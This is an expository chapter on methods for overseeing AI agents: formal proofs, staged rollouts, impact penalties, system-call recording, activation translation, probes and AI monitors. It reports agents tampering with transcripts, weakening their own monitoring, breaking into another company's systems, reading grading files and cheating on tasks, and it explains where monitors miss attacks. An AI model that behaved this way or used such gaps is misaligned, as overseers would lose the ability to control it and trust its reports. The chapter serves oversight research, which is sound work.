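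Code outside a proof can also fail. *log who watches the watchers* recounts how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs use when they run. The proof about zlib was not at fault, but anyone running the verified zlib was also running the runtime. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems that ran across several machines. All 16 came from assumptions that the proofs relied on, such as how unverified networking code would behave.

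In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about proofs but gets little confidence from the phrase "formally verified", because people use it to mean many different things. An overseer should therefore ask what was proved and which parts of the system the proof leaves out. The fuzz test of zlib shows that testing is still useful after a proof, because a test runs the whole system, including the parts that the proof assumes are correct.

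### Proofs about physical things

A proof about a program assumes that the processor follows its instructions. A cosmic ray can break this assumption by flipping a bit, and so can someone who heats the chip with a hair dryer. Some engineers have extended such proofs down to the design of the chip, but these proofs then assume that the factory made the chip as designed. A proof that a program returns the right answer also may not cover how long the program takes, and timing can reveal something about a secret key.

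Proofs about physical systems can still be useful if their assumptions include how accurate the equipment must be. For the controller that held Lorenz's simple rule near two thirds, a kernel could check a proof that the gap stays within a fixed bound for an unlimited number of steps, as long as the sensor is as accurate as stated. An engineer would then need to test the sensor, which is a much smaller job than predicting the system's whole future.

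A machine-checked proof still depends on describing the right system. A proof might show that a controller sends the correct signal to a light switch, but that doesn't rule out a fire caused by a faulty switch.

### Building places that proofs can cover

One response is to change the world so that more of it can be described exactly. A computer scientist who works on formal verification has proposed doing this for parts of the economy. The idea is to choose an activity that machines can run without people, design the place and the machines together so that their behaviour is easy to reason about, and specify exactly what goes in and out.

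Computers already work this way. Their circuits turn varying voltages into clean bits, so programmers can ignore electricity almost entirely. In the proposal, a factory could be designed on the same principle. Machines would follow fixed, clearly marked paths, so they wouldn't need to interpret a cluttered scene. No people would be inside, so the machines wouldn't need to understand speech or avoid workers. The specification would describe the goods that leave the factory and forbid harmful emissions through its walls. Inside, AI systems could use software that no person can read, as long as every change came with a proof that the factory still met the specification.

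A proof of the whole factory would also expose many mistakes in the specifications of its parts. In CrowdStrike's crash, for example, one component supplied 20 values and another expected 21. If each had a formal specification, the author of a combined proof would have to show that the first component's specification guarantees what the second's requires, and the mismatch would make that impossible. People would therefore have to check only the outermost specification, which covers the factory's required effects on the outside world, and the innermost one, which covers how its equipment behaves.

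The innermost specification is hard to write for a factory because it has to cover friction, wear and chemistry as well as logic. The proposal acknowledges this, and that a rival could make the assumptions false by sabotaging the building. The approach seems most promising for warehouses and production lines, which companies already simplify for robots. It offers much less to an overseer whose AI works in a hospital or negotiates with customers, where people are the purpose of the activity and can't be removed from it.

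### Why markets and genomes resist

A trading firm can prove many properties of its own software. For example, Knight Capital could have specified that its router never builds up more than $2 million of positions that no customer ordered. An attempt to prove this for the old Power Peg code would have failed, because nothing in that code stopped it from sending more orders. But a proof about the new program would not have covered the server that still ran the old one.

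But the selling program in the 2010 crash did what its designers intended, so a proof would only have confirmed that. The harm depended on how other traders reacted. No one has an exact description of those traders, and a published one would soon become inaccurate as traders exploited it. The proposal for specifiable regions extends to economic zones where only AI agents trade, under rules that make them easier to reason about. Even there, all the agents could sell at once while each kept to its own limits.

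Because an exchange controls the computer that matches buyers with sellers, it could prove the narrower claim that no trade ever takes place outside the price bands, whatever the traders do. The bands would still permit a slow fall in prices.

The Signal proofs start from a precise specification of what each processor instruction does. Biologists have no such specification for the cell, so a proof checker could verify that a gene differs from the usual one by a single letter, but not that the patient will stay healthy. "Healthy" would also be very hard to define exactly. Cells sometimes miscopy their DNA too, so the sequence can change after the proof is finished.

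In biology, redesign helps with the equipment, which people build. The maker of a benchtop DNA synthesizer could prove that its software never starts a job without a valid authorisation. But whether the authorisation was wise would still depend on the list of sequences of concern, which biologists compile from experiments.

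## Watching effects, system events and the model's internals

When a proof isn't possible, an overseer can still watch what an action does to the world, what it makes a computer do, or what happens inside the model that chose it.

### Halting and undoing

*Outcome monitoring* means watching the effects of actions and halting or reversing the actions if they cause harm, instead of judging them in advance. Trading halts and staged software releases work this way. The overseer doesn't have to know which detail caused the harm, but the harm has to appear early enough for someone to act, and it has to be reversible.

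Suppose a company installs an update on 1 per cent of its machines on Monday morning, 10 per cent on Tuesday, half on Wednesday and the rest on Thursday. If a fault crashes machines within an hour, it reaches only the first 1 per cent. If it takes 36 hours to show, it reaches 10 per cent, and if it takes a week, it reaches all of them. The first group also has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If a fault crashes one machine in 10,000, a group of 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of having even one crash. The company needs about 30,000 machines for a 95 per cent chance.

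CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 was close to the best case for this approach, because the crashes were immediate and obvious. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it. But many of the crashed machines couldn't start up properly to receive the repair, so staff had to fix them by hand. Repairing the machines also couldn't undo harm that had already happened, such as cancelled flights.

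A leaked key is much worse, because the thief takes a copy, the owner still has the original, and everything keeps working. A cap on outgoing data won't help, since a secret key for the curve P-256 is only 32 bytes and a limit of one megabyte a day leaves room for more than 31,000 of them. Two other measures help, though neither gets back what the thief has already read. If the owner replaces the key every 30 days, a stolen one stops opening new records after 15 days on average, even if nobody noticed the theft. The owner can also plant a decoy key that has no legitimate use, so that any attempt to use it raises an alarm.

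A released organism may reproduce for years before it causes visible harm, and by then stopping further releases doesn't stop the spread. In 1935 Australian officials released about 2,400 young cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. There are now probably more than 200 million, and nobody knows how to remove them. A released species can occasionally be eliminated, as Brazil had done by 1940 with an invasive African mosquito that spread malaria, but that campaign employed thousands of workers. Disease surveillance can detect a harmful release but can't end it. The useful stages of testing therefore come before release, first in a laboratory and then in a sealed greenhouse, and they work only to the extent that the greenhouse resembles the field.

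People can often arrange in advance for an agent's actions to be reversible. A computer can keep deleted files for 30 days, and a bank can hold payments overnight. Someone may notice during the 30 days that a file is gone and ask for it back. But a held payment has no effects yet for anyone to notice, so the delay helps only if somebody examines the payment before it goes out.

### Asking an agent to change very little

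Limits and stages have to be set up one at a time, by someone who has thought of the danger. Some researchers have looked for a general limit instead, by giving an AI a reason to avoid large effects of any kind. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, express the AI's goal as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the reward for the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. Because u has a maximum and R doesn't, doing the task slightly better can't make up for an enormous impact.

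R is hard to define. Every action moves air molecules, and because the weather is chaotic, it probably changes which storms occur some weeks later. If R counted every difference, simply switching the AI on would have an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world with a very large number of coarse variables, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. They then compare probabilities instead of actual outcomes. Let X mean that someone switched the AI on, ¬X that nobody did, and V a complete list of values for the variables. One version of the measure is

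R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

where the maximum is over all possible lists V.

Suppose the only variable is whether it rains in Dhaka on a certain day next year, and the chance is 12 per cent whether the AI is on or off. R is then zero, even though the AI's cooling fan may well determine whether it rains. If the AI could raise the chance to 60 per cent, R would be 0.48. The measure counts only effects that somebody could have chosen. In the paper's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and votes for the other candidate, who wins. Armstrong and Levinstein count this as low impact because many minor events could have swung such a close election.

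This is a reasonable way to treat chaos, but it works badly for details that machines copy exactly. A wrong comparison sign in a login check changes none of those variables until somebody exploits it. The AI also calculates the penalty from its own predictions, so it isn't penalised for a mistake it hasn't noticed. The designers could add a variable for whether strangers can log in, but defining that precisely would mean writing much of a specification. Armstrong and Levinstein, however, wanted to stop a very powerful AI from remaking the world, which would change many variables at once.

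Describing effects coarsely also doesn't determine which variables matter. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be a trivial effect compared with shifting the orbits. People care far more about the deaths, so a measure of impact has to include some account of what people value.

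Naiff and Goel also show how much an AI's behavior depends on the world it uses for comparison. If it compares the present with the day it started, it has a reason to undo changes people have made since. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it has a reason to reverse its own past work, even when people now rely on it. A self-driving car that compares acting now with doing nothing from now on would treat a crash as the normal outcome of entering a bend.

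Another family of measures penalises actions that are hard to reverse. The reachability of an earlier state is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to return to it and γ is slightly below 1, and the penalty is 1 − γᴺ. With γ = 0.99, moving a chair that takes ten steps to put back gets a penalty of about 0.1, and smashing a vase gets a penalty of 1. Burning down a library would also get a penalty of 1, so later versions consider how many other states the action makes unreachable. Nobody can put every molecule of the chair back exactly where it was, so these measures also need a coarse description of states.

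### Recording what the computer did

Some harmful actions leave evidence in the computer long before anyone feels the effects. A program must ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact another machine, and these requests are called *system calls*. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) run an agent inside an isolated virtual machine and record the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts.

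This record is more detailed than the agent's own log, in which a whole script may take up one line. In one task, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Its log listed a single piece of code, while the system record showed that the code connected to a reference database 35 times to look up seven titles. In another example, a tampered script sends the user's private keys to an unknown server. The agent's log would show only that the script ran successfully, but the system record would show a program opening the keys and contacting the server.

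Agents may also tamper with their own logs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out more skilful ones that it had missed.

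Nobody wants to read thousands of system calls, so AgentSpy reduces each run to the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the machines it contacted, with a count for each. It then measures how similar two runs are. If p(r) and q(r) are the shares of resource r in the two runs, the similarity for one type of resource is

Σ min(p(r), q(r)) / Σ max(p(r), q(r)).

If one run makes five sixths of its connections to one site and a sixth to another, and a second run splits its connections equally between the two sites, their similarity is (1/2 + 1/6) / (5/6 + 1/2), or 0.5. A developer can use unusually low scores to decide which run to look at first.

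Bühler and colleagues tried this on 77 tasks with three models and ran each task three times. In 92.2 per cent of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more similar to each other than sets that included runs of another task. The researchers then found behaviour that a supervisor who saw only the test results would have missed. Among the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test, an agent did something unrelated to the task in 16 (18 per cent), usually contacting a site it didn't need. In six, all with the same model, it read the files used to grade it.

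In a separate trial, they used fixed rules to look for forbidden actions, such as reading a private key or changing files outside the agent's workspace. They planted five kinds of harmful instructions in an agent's guidance. The agent carried them out in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules caught 14 of those. The rules raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs, 25 of which had no planted instruction, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9 per cent. Recording didn't measurably slow the agents, but their running times varied so much that the test could have detected only a large slowdown.

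All four misses came from one kind of attack, in which a script changed a project setting so that a later upload could go to a stranger. The upload didn't happen during the run, and changing the setting broke no rule. Developers could write a rule for that setting, but someone would have to think of it first.

An ordinary edit is even harder to check. AgentSpy's summary would show that the agent wrote to the file containing the login check, whether or not the edit was correct. System records are good evidence of what an agent accessed, but much weaker evidence of whether what it wrote was right. They also depend on an operating system and a recorder that the agent can't alter.

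### Translating the model's internal activity

If an agent wrote the wrong comparison sign on purpose, the model may contain some trace of that purpose. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and calculates with them before it produces more words. Many models also write out their reasoning, which overseers can read, but models increasingly solve problems without writing the steps down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

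Researchers at Anthropic therefore trained a model to translate activations into ordinary text. Nobody has a correct translation to compare with, so they use two copies of the model. The first receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close match, and the researchers score the result as

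1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The translators reached 0.6 to 0.8, according to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the translation suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the translation to a mouse, turned the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model's calculation. About half the time, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The translation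 had therefore picked up something that the model used.

Translation can also reveal things a model doesn't write down. On a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the translations showed signs 16 per cent of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so. In a harder trial, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated investigator to find it. Translations helped the investigator, although it still usually failed. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with them, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools.

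The translations sometimes include invented details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the translation may name a king the passage never mentioned. The general theme is usually right, so Anthropic's researchers read for themes that recur and check them by other methods. Because the details are unreliable, translation is a poor way to find one wrong character. It could still reveal that an agent was thinking about how to avoid detection, as it did when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. An overseer could then have someone examine the code closely.

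Translation also takes a lot of computation, because describing each activation takes hundreds of words or word fragments. At 300 per activation, a transcript of 100,000 fragments would need 30 million fragments of explanation. A *probe*, a small program trained to recognise one pattern in the activations, needs less computation. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells tools of this kind, describes probes that detect when a model is earning its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. A probe recognises only the pattern its makers trained it to find.

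Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

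Even a perfect translation of a model's activations would miss honest mistakes. The Debian maintainer who removed the wrong line from OpenSSL in 2006 wanted to get rid of some warnings. If an AI agent had made the same edit for the same reason, its activations would have contained nothing suspicious. A system record would have shown a routine change to one file, and the programs that used the library kept working for almost 20 months.

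### Estimating how often a model would cause catastrophe

All these methods observe a model as it runs, so they can miss very rare behaviour. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a one in a thousand chance of revealing it. With a billion uses a day, it would happen about once a day.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate such probabilities from the model's own numbers, without waiting for an example. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, describes the plan in stages. Researchers would note each new structure as it forms during a model's training. They would use those notes to improve an *estimator*, a program that calculates how the model behaves on average over a range of inputs. They would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action and train the model until that estimate was acceptably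 small.

The estimator must never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC's example is estimating whether numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 530 that score +1 and 470 that score −1, the usual method assumes that the rest are similar and estimates the average as 60/1,000, or 0.06. ARC's method starts from an argument that the two kinds should balance and corrects it only for the numbers checked, which gives 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. The true average is very close to zero, so ARC's method does better here.

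If the starting argument were wrong, the second method could do very badly. ARC answers that any such failure has a reason, which somebody could add to the estimator. The caution makes sense for AI because training shapes a model to look good to the people who test it, and a deceptive model could behave well on exactly the cases they try.

So far ARC has an estimator that beats random testing for simple networks, on average over random settings and with random inputs. Real models have settings shaped by training, and they receive requests from people. According to the account, ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of structure that comes from training. The group has spent little time on realistic inputs or on defining which outcomes count as good or catastrophic.

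Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a model this way, an estimator that saw only the finished version could be useless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to observe training from the start, but it doesn't yet have a method that today's overseers could use.

### Who monitors the monitor?

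People can't read every system record or translated activation, so other AIs do most of the monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside these companies and check, among other things, whether the monitors cover every place where agents run, whether they would detect an agent that had gone out of control, and whether anyone has good reason to trust them.

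Monitoring can fail simply because the monitor isn't running or agents have weakened it. Henry quotes OpenAI's finding that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, had it been running. In October 2026 OpenAI also reported that agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work. A monitor should therefore run where the agent has no permission to change it, and the agent should automatically lose its access if the monitor stops reporting.

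Sometimes a model monitors itself. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation for harmful requests just after it replies. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the most serious, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Those figures measure agreement with another AI, so they leave out any harmful conversations that both missed. The method is also meant to catch people who misuse Claude, whereas a model trying to deceive its overseers would have a reason to report nothing wrong with its own work.

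If a second AI checks the first, people still have to decide whether to trust the second. AgentSpy's rules avoid this problem because they are fixed and specific. A person can read the rule against opening private keys, and anyone can run it again on a stored record and get the same answer. But a fixed rule catches only what somebody thought to forbid. An AI monitor may notice something nobody anticipated, such as the altered project setting that AgentSpy missed, but how often it would do so is much harder to establish.
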